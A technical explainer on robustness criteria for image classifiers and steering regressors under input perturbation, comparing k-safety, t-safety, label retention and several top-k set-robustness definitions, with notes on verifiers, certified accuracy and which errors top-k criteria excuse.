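# Top-k and tolerance criteria for the safety of classifiers and regressors under input perturbation

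## What it means for a prediction to survive a change in its input

A machine-learning model is robust to a change in its input when its output stays the same, or close enough for the purpose at hand. Many trained networks are not robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs that a person cannot tell from the original but that make the network give a different answer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the systematic study of such inputs to the security question of whether someone could evade a classifier by adding a malicious perturbation. Inputs can also change without an attacker. When a camera tilts, fog comes in or the light fades, the model receives a different image of the same scene.

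The criterion for whether a prediction survives a change in its input depends on the type of output. For a classifier, one can require that the new label be among the k labels it ranked highest before the change. For a regressor, one can require that the output move by no more than a tolerance t. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, call these requirements k-safety and t-safety and treat both as cases of one general definition of safety.

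### A ranking and an angle

An image classifier trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs sorted under 1,000 labels, computes one score, called a logit, per label for each input image x. The model predicts the label with the highest score. The set top(x, k) contains the k labels with the highest scores, and top-k accuracy is the share of test images whose correct label is in that set. Top-k accuracy can be much higher than ordinary accuracy. The error rates that Pei and colleagues list for MobileNet, a compact classifier, correspond to 70.7 percent accuracy for k = 1 and 89.5 percent for k = 5.

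A driving model that takes a frame from a front camera and outputs a steering angle performs regression. Its output is a number on a continuous scale, so there are no classes to rank. Engineers score the model by how far its angles are from reference angles, for instance by the mean squared difference.

### Describing the change

A transformation T(x; c) changes the input x by an amount set by the parameter c. Brightening adds c to every pixel value, a contrast change multiplies every pixel value by c, and a rotation turns the image by c degrees. The parameter range C is the set of c values for which the model must meet the safety criterion, such as every angle from −2 to 2 degrees.

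Weather has no such obvious parameter, but one can construct it. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained small steering networks in a driving simulator and rendered each stretch of road twice from the same camera position, once in clear conditions and once in fog. Blending the two frames gives a transformation with a single dial s, where x is the clear frame:

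T(x; s) = x + s · (x_fog − x), with s between 0 and 1.

An attacker who can alter pixels one by one also fits the scheme. In that case c is itself an array of numbers as large as the image, and T(x; c) = x + c. The parameter range is then a ball, the set of all c whose size is at most some radius ε, and the size depends on the norm that measures it. Two norms dominate the literature:

- the l2 norm, ‖c‖₂ = √(c₁² + c₂² + …), the ordinary Euclidean length;
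- the l-infinity norm, ‖c‖∞ = max |cᵢ|, the largest change to any single value.

A perturbation radius can be interpreted only if the norm is known. For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. If one of them changes by 0.1, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white, the l2 and l-infinity norms of the change are both 0.1. If all of them change by 0.1, the l-infinity norm is still 0.1, but the l2 norm is about 38.8.

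A ball is also a much larger set than a one-parameter transformation. Brightening by up to 0.1 covers only a short line inside the l-infinity ball of radius 0.1, and the rest of that ball contains every other pattern of pixel changes up to the same limit. Ghalan and colleagues object that a ball large enough to hold a night-time image also holds images no camera can form. A useful model will almost certainly fail somewhere in so large a set, and the failure may be on an image that could never occur. Their conclusion that a bound over the ball is uninformative about real disturbances is a little too strong, since a proof over the whole ball would cover the night-time image as well.

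### Local and global safety

The general definition needs one more ingredient, a check P that passes or fails on the model's output. For a steering model, P might test whether the angle has stayed close to the original one, or whether the car has crashed. Pei and colleagues call a model f locally safe at x if

P( f(T(x; c)) ) holds for every c in C,

and globally safe if it is locally safe at every possible input x.

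The most widely studied case is ordinary local robustness, which requires that the top label stay the same under every perturbation inside a ball around the input. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) defines this as F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, where F(x) is the predicted label.

No classifier on real-valued inputs that uses more than one label can meet the global version of this requirement. If two inputs have different labels, then any series of points less than ε apart along the straight line from one to the other must include two neighbours with different labels, and the classifier is robust at neither. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with one input feature and five training points. The fitted classifier labels all five correctly, but its boundary is at about 0.695, so a change of 0.01 to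 the training point at 0.7 can change its predicted label.

They conclude from the result that trying to certify robustness is futile, but it rules out only claims about every input. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) makes a narrower claim, restricting the requirement to inputs on which the highest score exceeds the second-highest by a set margin. Most other work makes local claims, about one test input at a time, in the hope that what holds on a representative sample will hold on similar inputs. In *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, an overview of their group's tools, Pei, Wang and colleagues write that the guarantees cover individual inputs and "should hopefully also generalize".

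### Why an unchanged label is sometimes the wrong demand

Even locally, the baseline can penalise a model for harmless behaviour. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet-1k and found more than one valid label on 33.3 percent of them. One photograph whose official label is "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. The official label often reflects only the search query that retrieved the picture. This share depends on how thoroughly annotators look, and earlier relabelling efforts reported between 11.0 and 21.6 percent, but even 11.0 percent is thousands of images. The list of labels also contains synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer".

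Suppose slightly dimming that photograph changes the classifier's answer from "mouse" to "keyboard". Both answers are right, but the change violates local robustness. Leino and Fredrikson add cases where the new answer is wrong but understandable, such as "jaguar" for a leopard. To satisfy the strict criterion, a model must keep a margin between such labels and abstain where it cannot.

The baseline does not apply directly to regressors. Almost any change to a camera frame shifts the predicted steering angle slightly, so nearly every model would fail a test that required identical outputs. Such a test would also serve no purpose, because a frame has no single true steering angle and a car can drive safely with many slightly different ones.

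The two criteria of Pei and colleagues loosen the baseline in the way each output allows. A classifier is k-safe at x if

top(T(x; c), 1) ⊆ top(x, k) for every c in C,

and a regressor is t-safe at x if

|f(T(x; c)) − f(x)| ≤ t for every c in C.

If the classifier ranks the original image leopard, jaguar, cheetah, then under k = 2 a darker copy may be classified as leopard or jaguar, but classifying it as cheetah is a violation. Setting k = 1 means the top label must never change. Other papers constrain more than the new top label, for instance by requiring the whole top-k set to stay fixed, and those requirements are not equivalent to k-safety. If a steering model outputs 3.0 degrees on the original frame and the tolerance t is 0.5 degrees, every altered frame must give an angle between 2.5 and 3.5 degrees. The choice of t should depend more on the vehicle and the road than on the network.

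Unlike the requirement that a label stay unchanged, t-safety can hold at every input. If a regressor's output never changes by more than L per unit of change in the input, the regressor is t-safe everywhere for perturbations of size up to t/L.

The term k-safety can be confused with "2-safety", which in program verification means a property that compares two runs of a program. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) uses "2-safety" in this sense, so the 2 is the number of runs, not the number of labels.

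### Finding a violation and proving there is none

One bad value of c is enough to show that a model is unsafe, and anyone can confirm it by running the model on the altered input. If a search finds no bad value, the model may be safe, or the search may have missed one.

A steering network can pass at full perturbation strength and fail at a lower one. Ghalan and colleagues averaged the steering deviation along a whole route and divided it by their tolerance, so that values up to 1 pass. A network trained only on clear images scored 0.69 in full-strength fog on an urban road and 0.37 in full-strength low sun, so a tester who tried only zero and full strength would have approved it in both conditions. But it failed at intermediate strengths, scoring 1.01 at a fog strength of 0.41 and 1.87 at a low-sun strength of 0.60.

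More test points would have caught those failures, but some violations are much harder to find. *SoundnessBench* (2024) contains 26 networks trained to err at 206 planted points and behave well nearly everywhere else, so that standard attacks miss the violations.

A proof covers the whole range of input changes at once. A verifier is a program that takes a model, an input and a range of changes, and returns a proof that the criterion holds, a counterexample, or "unknown". The annual competition for verifiers awards ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

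*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if the criterion holds whenever the verifier answers "true", and complete if it answers "true" whenever the criterion holds. Under this definition of completeness, an attack program that answers "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, but its "true" answers don't prove that the criterion holds. Brau and colleagues call a verifier complete only if it produces a counterexample whenever the model is not robust, which excludes such a program.

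A sound method can fail to prove a true property. Suppose a network computes f(x) = 2x − x for an input between 0 and 1. The true output is x, so it moves by at most 0.5 from its value at x = 0.5, and the network is t-safe for t = 0.6. Interval arithmetic, which bounds outputs with little computation, treats the two terms as independent. Since 2x lies in [0, 2] and x lies in [0, 1], it bounds the difference by [−1, 2]. This bound is sound because it contains the true range, but it allows a move of 1.5, so the verifier returns "unknown". Cutting the input range into ten equal pieces and bounding each one separately shrinks the combined result to [−0.1, 1.1], which limits the move to 0.6 and proves the network t-safe.

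Complete verifiers continue this kind of splitting until they have resolved every case. Complete verification is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, the common artificial neurons that output max(0, z), and all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

A verifier can have bugs even if its method is sound on paper. The planted violations in *SoundnessBench* exposed bugs in three established verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 competition. The proof also assumes that the network computes with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds, so its results can depend on the order of operations. In double precision, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of such operations, and every verifier they tested failed to bound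 the deployed version's output.

Those networks have to be built maliciously. In ordinary networks, the discrepancy matters mostly for outputs that lie almost exactly on the boundary. The competition's organisers encountered such cases in 2026, when they reran every reported counterexample in one fixed software environment. If the output violated the property only within a margin of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample received its points, but the organisers did not count the example against rival tools that had proved the property.

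### Certified accuracy

A certificate is a proof, or a statement with a known probability of error, that a criterion holds at one input for every change in a given range. It concerns only stability. Brau and colleagues stress that if a model is confidently wrong at x, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong in the neighbourhood of x.

Researchers therefore measure correctness and robustness together. Certified accuracy, which some papers call verified-robust accuracy or certified robust accuracy, is the share of test inputs that the model handles correctly and that a verifier certifies as robust. It is a lower bound on the share that is both correct and robust, because a sound but incomplete verifier misses some robust inputs. Attacks provide an upper bound. Suppose a classifier labels 71 of 100 test images correctly, an attack finds violations on 25 of those, and a verifier certifies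 30 of the rest. The true share is between 30 and 46 percent, because 16 images remain unresolved. A better verifier might raise the lower bound without any change to the model, so low certified accuracy can reflect a fragile model or a weak proof method.

Certified accuracy also depends on the criterion. Raising k or t can only add certifiable inputs, and at k = 1,000 every ImageNet classifier is k-safe on every image. A steering model also needs a threshold for which predictions count as correct, such as an angle within one degree of the reference, so its certified accuracy depends on two tolerances, one for error and one for drift.

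## Five different requirements called top-k stability

Research on top-k predictions uses similar names for at least five requirements, and a classifier can meet one and fail another on the same image. Depending on the requirement, the new first label, one chosen label or a whole set of labels must stay fixed.

Below, x′ is an altered input T(x; c), and "for every x′" means for every c in the parameter range, which always includes a value that leaves the input unchanged. In the running example, k is 2 and there are three labels, which the model ranks A, B, C on the original image. Until the discussion of ties, no two labels have equal scores.

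### The definitions

The k-safety criterion of Pei and colleagues compares the new first label with the old shortlist:

top(x′, 1) ⊆ top(x, k) for every x′.

Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, pick one label l and require that it stay on the new shortlist:

l ∈ top(x′, k) for every x′.

This is label retention. Jia and colleagues state it for smoothed classifiers, which rank labels by how often a base model predicts them on noisy copies of the input, but the requirement makes sense for any classifier.

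k-safety requires the label ranked first on the altered image to be in the original image's top k, whereas label retention requires a given label l to be in the altered image's top k. Suppose the original top 2 are A and B, and l is A. If the altered image gives the order C, A, B, label retention holds because A is still in the top 2, but 2-safety fails because C was not in the original top 2. If the order is B, C, A, 2-safety holds because B was in the original top 2, but label retention fails because A is now third. The two criteria are equivalent for k = 1 if l is the label the model originally ranked first.

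Leino and Fredrikson define the other three requirements. Top-k set robustness asks that the whole shortlist stay the same, in any order:

top(x′, k) = top(x, k) for every x′.

This amounts to retaining all k labels at once. Both sets have k members, so if the new top k contains every label of the original top k, it contains no others. In terms of scores, every label in the original top k must outscore every label outside it, on every altered image. k-safety requires much less. On each altered image, at least one label from the original top k must outscore every label outside it, and that label can differ from image to image.

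A similar term has a different meaning in search engine research. *RobustMask* (2025) calls a ranking model certified top-K robust if no manipulation can move a document from outside the top K into it. This closely resembles set robustness, except that the attacker edits one of the items being ranked rather than an image whose perturbation can change every label's score.

Relaxed top-K robustness lets the size of the set vary from image to image, up to a limit K:

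for some j ≤ K, top(x′, j) = top(x, j) for every x′.

An image meets this requirement with j = 1 if its first label never changes, and with j = 2 if its first two labels swap places but no other label reaches the top two. The published formula puts these conditions in a different order, which changes its meaning, as explained later in this section.

Affinity robustness adds a restriction on which labels may share a set. Someone declares groups of interchangeable labels in advance, and the model must satisfy

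for some j and some group S, top(x′, j) = top(x, j) ⊆ S for every x′.

Leino and Fredrikson normally assume that each label belongs to at least one group, and a label may belong to several. The 100 labels in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, already come in 20 groups of five. Affinity robustness is the same as ordinary local robustness if every group contains a single label, and the same as relaxed top-K robustness if every set of K labels is a group. Other choices of groups give criteria between these two.

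A set-based criterion can easily be stricter than its purpose requires, as another of Leino and Fredrikson's examples shows. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its networks choose among five instructions: hard left, left, clear of conflict, right and hard right. Earlier work on these networks required that the instruction shift by at most one step. Leino and Fredrikson express this by making each pair of neighbouring instructions a group. Suppose the original ranking starts with left, then clear of conflict, and the altered ranking starts with clear of conflict, right, left. The instruction has moved only one step, which the earlier requirement allows, but affinity robustness fails because the first label and the top-2 set have both changed. Affinity robustness with these pairs is sufficient for the one-step rule, but stricter than the rule itself.

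### Which requirement implies which

The table compares the five requirements when k = K = 2, the retained label is A, and no affinity group has more than two labels. Each cell shows whether the row's requirement implies the column's. Each "no" comes with an altered order that meets the row's requirement but violates the column's.

| If this holds | k-safety | retention of A | top-k set robustness | relaxed top-K robustness | affinity robustness |
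|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-safety | – | no: B, C, A | no: B, C, A | no: B, C, A | no: B, C, A |
| retention of A | no: C, A, B | – | no: C, A, B | no: C, A, B | no: C, A, B |
| top-k set robustness | yes, via relaxed | yes, via relaxed | – | yes (1) | no: B, A, C, if A and B share no group |
| relaxed top-K robustness | yes (2) | yes (3) | no: A, C, B | – | no: B, A, C, if A and B share no group |
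| affinity robustness | yes, via relaxed | yes, via relaxed | no: A, C, B | yes (4) | – |

The numbered entries hold for any k, with K = k:

1. If the top-k set never changes, relaxed top-K robustness holds with j = k.
2. If the top-j set never changes for some j ≤ k, the first label of x′ lies in top(x′, j) = top(x, j), which is part of top(x, k).
3. Under the same assumption, A lies in top(x, j) = top(x′, j), which is part of top(x′, k).
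4. A group of at most k labels can contain a top-j set only if j ≤ k, so the j that affinity robustness supplies also serves for relaxed top-K robustness.

k-safety and label retention are thus the two weakest requirements, and neither implies the other. Relaxed top-K robustness implies both, and it follows from either set robustness or affinity robustness. Ordinary local robustness implies every requirement in the table except top-k set robustness.

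The retained label has to be the model's own first label, and group size has to be limited. If the retained label were B, relaxed top-K robustness would no longer guarantee retention, since the altered order A, C, B satisfies it with j = 1 but moves B to third place. Set robustness would still protect B, because it protects every label on the shortlist. If one group contained all three labels, affinity robustness would hold trivially with j = 3, and even the order C, B, A would pass, although it breaks every other requirement in the table.

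### What a larger k does

Raising k makes k-safety easier to meet, because every label in top(x, k) is also in top(x, k + 1). Pei and colleagues count fewer violations as k grows, with the largest drop between k = 1 and k = 2. Label retention also becomes easier to meet for the same reason, and relaxed top-K robustness becomes easier to meet as K grows because there are more values of j to choose from.

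Top-k set robustness has no such order. It depends on the gap between the scores in places k and k + 1, which can be wide for one k and narrow for the next. Suppose four labels have scores 8, 5, 4.9 and 1, and the permitted changes can shift the difference between any two scores by up to 1. The top-1 set is robust because the first label leads the second by 3. The top-2 set is not, because the second label leads the third by only 0.1. The top-3 set is robust because the third label leads the fourth by 3.9, and the top-4 set can't change because there are only four labels.

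So a top-1 robust image need not be top-2 robust. Leino and Fredrikson show this with an example in which the second label cannot overtake the first but the third can overtake the second. They went beyond set robustness mainly because they wanted a criterion that, like top-k accuracy, always becomes more lenient as k grows. Because set robustness lacks this property, its figure for k = 5 may be above or below the figure for k = 1 on the same model, and neither result would indicate an error.

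Because j can vary, relaxed top-2 robustness can hold at every input, whereas ordinary local robustness cannot once a classifier uses more than one label. For example, a classifier whose input is a single number could rank labels A, B and C by how close the input is to their centres at −5, 5 and 15. The first label changes at 0 and 10, and the top-2 set changes only at 5, from {A, B} to {B, C}. If the input can shift by at most 2, no input can reach both kinds of boundary, so the top-2 set is stable near 0 and 10, and the first label is stable everywhere else.

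Top-2 set robustness on its own fails near 5, so it has the same obstacle as the strict criterion, but at a different point. When inputs have two or more dimensions, three regions can meet at a point, and K = 2 is no longer enough there. Relaxed top-2 robustness can still be a large improvement over strict robustness. On a synthetic two-dimensional data set with four overlapping classes, Leino and Fredrikson show that a model trained for strict robustness has to reject some of the data points, while a model trained for relaxed top-2 robustness labels them as accurately as an ordinary model does.

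### One set for all altered images, or one for each

The definition that Leino and Fredrikson print for relaxed top-K robustness reads, in the notation used here:

for every x′ there is some j ≤ K such that top(x′, j) = top(x, j).

Because j is chosen after x′, it can differ from one altered image to another, whereas the definition given earlier requires a single j that works for all of them.

The two readings give different results for a small classifier. Let the score of A be 3, the score of C be 1 and the score of B be 2 + 2c, where c runs from −1 to 1 and c = 0 is the original input. The original order is A, B, C. At c = 1 the scores of A, B and C are 3, 4 and 1, so the order is B, A, C. The first label has changed, but the top-2 set is still {A, B}. At c = −1 the scores are 3, 0 and 1, so the order is A, C, B. The first label is still A, but the top-2 set is now {A, C}. For K = 2 this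 classifier satisfies the printed formula, with j = 2 at c = 1 and j = 1 at c = −1. No single j works for both inputs, so the classifier fails the version with one j.

The rest of the paper indicates that the same j must work for all altered images. It explains the criterion as top-k robustness for some k between 1 and K, and describes a model that returns a set of labels which no permitted change can alter. The certificate also uses a j that depends only on x. For each j, it computes the smallest lead that any label in the top j has over any label outside it, after allowing for the largest possible change in scores, and it accepts the input if that lead is positive for at least one j. The proof in the supplement restates the definition with the existence of k placed before "for all x′".

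The printed order is therefore very likely a mistake. It doesn't invalidate any of the paper's certificates, because a j that works for all altered images also works for each one. The order doesn't affect the table above either, because its proofs treat one altered image at a time and each of its counterexamples uses only one.

Because of this slip, a verifier built from the formula would report that the criterion holds for the small classifier above, even though the model would have no valid set to return. The set {A} fails at c = 1, and {A, B} fails at c = −1.

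The two readings also require different counterexamples. Under the printed formula, a single altered image on which every j up to K fails is enough to refute the criterion. If the same j must work for all images, a refutation has to show that each j up to K fails on some image, which can take as many as K images. The rankings B, A, C and A, C, B refute the criterion together, but neither does alone. An attack that searches for one image on which every j fails would miss this kind of refutation.

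For K = 2, the printed formula is equivalent to 2-safety together with retention of A, for any number of labels. If both conditions hold, the new first label is A or B. If it is A, then j = 1 works. If it is B, then A must be second, so the top-2 set is unchanged and j = 2 works. The converse follows from entries 2 and 3 of the table.

The equivalence does not hold for K = 3. Let the original order be A, B, C, D and the altered order B, D, A, C. The new first label, B, was in the original top 3, and A is still in the top 3, but the top-1, top-2 and top-3 sets have all changed.

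The printed definition of affinity robustness has its quantifiers in the same order, so it needs the same correction. From here on, both names refer to the corrected definitions, which use a single set for all altered images.

### The true label or the model's own answer

A certificate for label retention applies to a specified label. The theorem of Jia and colleagues holds for any label l, and their certification algorithm takes l as an input. In their experiments, they set l to the true label of each test image. Their certified top-k accuracy at radius r is the share of test images whose true label provably stays in the top k under every perturbation of size less than r. An image whose true label is outside the top k before perturbation gets no positive radius and does not count toward this share.

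Leino and Fredrikson object that a certificate cannot depend on the true label of an image that arrives after deployment, because nobody knows that label. They also reject using the model's own first label instead. They argue that people use top-k predictions because any of the k labels might be right, so all k should get the same protection.

Their label-free version computes a certified radius for each of the k labels on the model's shortlist and takes the smallest. Within that radius all k labels stay on the shortlist, so the set does not change. This is top-k set robustness again. Because it does not relax local robustness, they recommend relaxed top-K robustness instead.

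The objection is valid for certificates in use, but not for the measurement or the theorem. Any accuracy figure needs true labels, including Leino and Fredrikson's own certified accuracy, and an operator could apply the theorem after deployment to any label of interest, such as each item on a displayed list. Jia and colleagues report a true-label figure of 62.8 percent on ImageNet for k = 5 at an l2 radius of 0.5, but a user with one new photograph cannot tell whether it belongs to that share.

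The true label is the better reference for a developer who wants to know how often the right answer will stay on a list that people read. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for attacks that paste an arbitrary pattern over one region of an image. The paper calls an image k-certified if its true label is in the top k both on the original and on every version with such a patch. One of its motivating cases is shopping apps that find a product from a photograph. A patch on the item can push the correct product down to second place or out of the first two, and a buyer who looks only at the top of the list may never see it.

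The model's own answer is the better reference when there are no annotations or when the system has to decide at run time whether to abstain. k-safety needs only the model's outputs, so it is convenient for testing commercial image-recognition services from outside, as Pei and colleagues did with five of them. However, it can count the correction of a mistake as a violation. Suppose the true label is C and the model ranks the original image A, B, C. If a brighter copy gives C, A, B, the top answer is now correct, but the change violates 2-safety.

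The same choice arises for ordinary adversarial examples. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes three ways to define a successful attack:

- prediction change: the model's label for x′ differs from its label for x;
- corrupted instance: the model's label for x′ differs from the true label of x;
- error region: the model's label for x′ differs from the true label of x′.

All three views agree when the model classifies x correctly and the alteration doesn't change the true label, but with shortlists they can disagree. Suppose A is both the true label and the model's first label, and the altered order is B, C, A. This order satisfies 2-safety, which is a prediction-change requirement, but fails the corrupted-instance requirement of retaining the true label. So for k above 1, two papers can reach different results for an image that the model classified correctly, even if both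 compute everything exactly.

The error-region view best matches what people want from a classifier, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that one usually cannot measure it because the altered images have no labels. The missing labels hardly matter for a slight rotation, but they do for large alterations. If a mask covers the mouse in a photograph of a desk, a criterion that keeps the original label still counts "mouse" as the correct answer, although the picture no longer shows one. There is still no agreed definition in current theory, and *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) defines robustness in all three ways.

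After deployment, the operator has only the received image, which an attacker may already have altered. If the permitted changes form a ball in some norm, a certificate computed around the received image z also covers the original x, because distance is symmetric and x is within ε of z whenever z is within ε of x. A k-safety certificate around z therefore guarantees that the label the model would have ranked first on x is among the k labels it shows for z. Certifying that the model's first label for z stays in the top k throughout the ball guarantees that this label would also have been in the top k for x.

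For a system that displays a shortlist, k-safety around the received image z is the more useful of the two criteria. If either criterion held at every possible input, the other would too, provided that every allowed transformation can be reversed. If an attacker can only darken images, for example, the certificate around z has to cover brightening, because the original image may have been brighter than z.

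### Ties and order

Real-valued scores rarely tie, but vote counts often do. When they tie, the definitions depend on how the software fills the top k. Leino and Fredrikson include every label whose score is at least the k-th highest, so scores of 5, 3 and 3 give a top-2 set with three members. Their proof assumes distinct scores. Jia and colleagues break ties at random. Zhou and colleagues, whose classifier ranks labels by votes, do not certify tied cases.

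Standard software libraries also handle ties differently. TensorFlow's *tf.math.in_top_k* counts all labels tied across the top-k boundary as in the top k. scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.top_k_accuracy_score* breaks ties in favor of the labels with the highest index numbers, so the result can depend on how the classes are numbered. For k-safety, the cautious rule is to leave labels tied across the boundary off the original shortlist and to treat every label tied for first place on an altered image as a possible winner.

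None of the five requirements fixes the order within a set of labels. *QuadAttacK* (Paniagua, Grainger and Wu, 2023) shows that attackers can control order as well as membership. On ImageNet classifiers, its method forces up to 20 chosen labels into the top places in a chosen order. In the paper's example, a tool sorts patients into seven levels of cancer risk. An attacker who wants to delay treatment could replace "very high" with the list "moderate, low, minimal", which looks more plausible to staff than a jumbled list.

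That attack brings in new labels, so a check on the set could catch it, but the check would miss a pure reordering. If the top three labels change from very high, high and moderate to moderate, high and very high, the image passes both 3-safety and top-3 set robustness. Ruling this out requires top(x′, j) = top(x, j) for every j from 1 to k, whereas relaxed top-K robustness requires it for only one j. Jia and colleagues left certificates for the order of the top k to future work.

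## Which errors a top-k criterion excuses

All five top-k requirements can let an attacker change a classifier's first label. The argument for allowing this has three steps:

- Some labels overlap, so for some images more than one answer is acceptable.
- An attacker who can only choose between acceptable answers does no harm.
- A model therefore doesn't have to keep those labels strictly apart.

Leino and Fredrikson make this case for satellite photographs, where an attacker's control over which plausible label appears "may be considered inconsequential" as long as the attacker cannot cause arbitrary mistakes. This argument supports a top-k criterion only if the labels a model ranks in its top k are the acceptable ones, an unstated assumption that is the argument's weakest step.

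### Overlapping labels

The ImageNet competition adopted top-5 scoring because labels overlap. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), labelling every object in over a million images was too expensive, so the competition gave each image one label and allowed programs five guesses.

In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) had people re-examine 10,000 ImageNet images and found that over a fifth contained objects from two or more classes. Top-1 accuracy was about ten percentage points lower on those images, but the gap nearly disappeared when naming any object in the picture counted as correct. For some pairs of classes, no model they examined did much better than chance at telling the two apart.

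The remaining images, nearly four fifths of the total, have a single labelled object. Tsipras and colleagues note that top-5 scoring inflates accuracy on these images by accepting wrong answers. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and most people can't distinguish them all, but a purebred terrier belongs to only one. Overlap justifies accepting particular labels on particular images, but a top-k criterion allows k guesses on every image, whichever labels they are.

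### Correct answers can still do harm

Suppose a photograph shows a rifle lying on a park bench, so "rifle" and "park bench" are both correct labels. If a content filter blocks weapons by checking only the first label, an attacker can get the photograph past the filter by moving "park bench" into first place, even though the classifier has made no error. The second step of the argument therefore holds only where nothing important depends on which correct label comes first, as in a searchable photo album.

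### Rank is not consequence

The larger problem is that a label can rank high without being acceptable. Suppose a classifier in a car scores the object ahead 6.0 for "pedestrian", 5.4 for "plastic bag" and below 3 for everything else. Dimming the image slightly swaps the top two labels, and the car drives on. If no permitted change does more than swap these two labels, the frame passes 2-safety. It also passes retention of "pedestrian", because that label is still second. Because the top-2 set is unchanged, the frame passes both top-2 set robustness and relaxed top-2 robustness as well.

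A classifier might rank six terrier breeds highest for a photograph of a Norfolk terrier, with "Norwich terrier" sixth. If a slight change to the photograph moves that label into first place, the classifier fails 5-safety, although the error is trivial for most purposes.

Scores reflect how well each label fits the image according to the model. They carry no information about what happens when the label is wrong. As a result, k-safety is most lenient where the model is most confused. A network that ranks "plastic bag" second for a pedestrian may make that swap under k = 2, while a network that ranks it ninth may not. (The second network is probably also harder to push that far.)

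One can reply that high-ranked labels usually resemble the right one, and that confusing similar things is usually harmless. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) provide evidence for the first claim in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They attacked 19,025 images that seven networks all classified correctly, and collected 289,244 cases in which an image altered to fool one network also fooled another. In 71 percent of these cases, the wrong label was among the five that the fooled network had ranked highest for the original image. A 5-safety test would count none of those cases as violations. When the original image showed a canine, 84.6 percent of the wrong labels were also canines.

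But 130 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels are canines. For cats and their relatives, which have only 13 labels, the corresponding figure was 51.3 percent. Resemblance is also a poor guide to harm outside such datasets. A 30 km/h sign looks much like an 80 km/h sign, but confusing them could be dangerous. Ozbulak and colleagues themselves ask whether confusing two brown dog breeds should count as much as misreading a road sign.

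The attacks behind these figures also weren't aimed at labels outside the top five. Ma, Virmaux and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles. Under a standard attack that accepts any wrong label, 80.0 percent of an ordinary network's errors stayed within the right broad category, compared with 84.5 percent of its errors on unaltered images. To find the serious errors, those outside the category, they had to aim the attack at each outside label in turn. A tester looking for violations of k-safety should likewise aim at each label outside the top k, because an ordinary attack may stop at an error that k-safety allows.

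### The same k on different lists of labels

Suppose the car's developers split "pedestrian" into "adult" and "child", and both labels outrank "plastic bag". The bag drops to third place, so 2-safety now forbids the swap it used to allow, although the danger on the road is the same. Similarly, merging all terrier breeds into one label would remove the terrier's failure at k = 5.

How permissive a given k is also depends on the number of labels. Leino and Fredrikson use K = 3 for EuroSAT, a satellite dataset with ten labels, and K = 5 for CIFAR-100. The smaller K is proportionally more permissive, since it covers 30 percent of the labels in EuroSAT, while K = 5 covers only 5 percent in CIFAR-100. If a classifier only sorts skin lesions into benign and malignant, a top-k criterion offers no intermediate level of tolerance, because k = 1 excuses no errors and every model passes at k = 2.

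Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, met the same difficulty with models that label every pixel of an image. If a pixel wavers between "car" and "truck", their method tries to certify the broader label "vehicle" where earlier methods would abstain. Certifying every pixel under one all-inclusive label would be trivial, so they reduce the credit for broad labels. With N labels in total, a correct certified label that covers G of them earns

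1 − log G / log N.

For a shortlist of k labels, G = k. With k = 5, the formula gives 0.77 if the full list has 1,000 labels but only 0.30 if it has ten. If k = N, the value is zero. The formula therefore corrects for the length of the full list, but it still doesn't distinguish a shortlist that pairs "pedestrian" with "cyclist" from one that pairs it with "plastic bag".

The ImageNet organisers compared top-1 error, top-5 error and a third measure that penalised a mistake less when the predicted and correct labels were close in the ImageNet hierarchy. The competing programs ranked in the same order on all three. So the choice of k may matter little for deciding which classifier is better on average, but it matters much more for deciding which errors a given classifier may make.

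### Shortlists and automatic actions

A person who picks from a displayed list needs the right answer to be on it. Label retention guarantees this when the retained label is the true one. Zhou and colleagues mention apps that identify medicinal herbs from photographs. If the correct herb drops from first to third on a list of five, an attentive user can still find it. But the guarantee does not cover the rest of the list, so a toxic herb could appear first. The guarantee also has little value if the list is longer than anyone will read. Zhou and colleagues found that PatchGuard, an earlier defence against patches, needed an average k of 199 to certify ImageNet images against a 16-pixel patch. A minority of very bad cases raised that average, as the median k was 1 even for 32-pixel patches.

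A machine that acts only on the first label does not benefit from the other entries and is exposed to every swap that k allows. For the car in the example, one such swap is enough. k-safety still limits which labels can come first, so it is useful if someone has checked that all k labels lead to acceptable actions. But the top k differ from image to image, so a single check before deployment is not enough.

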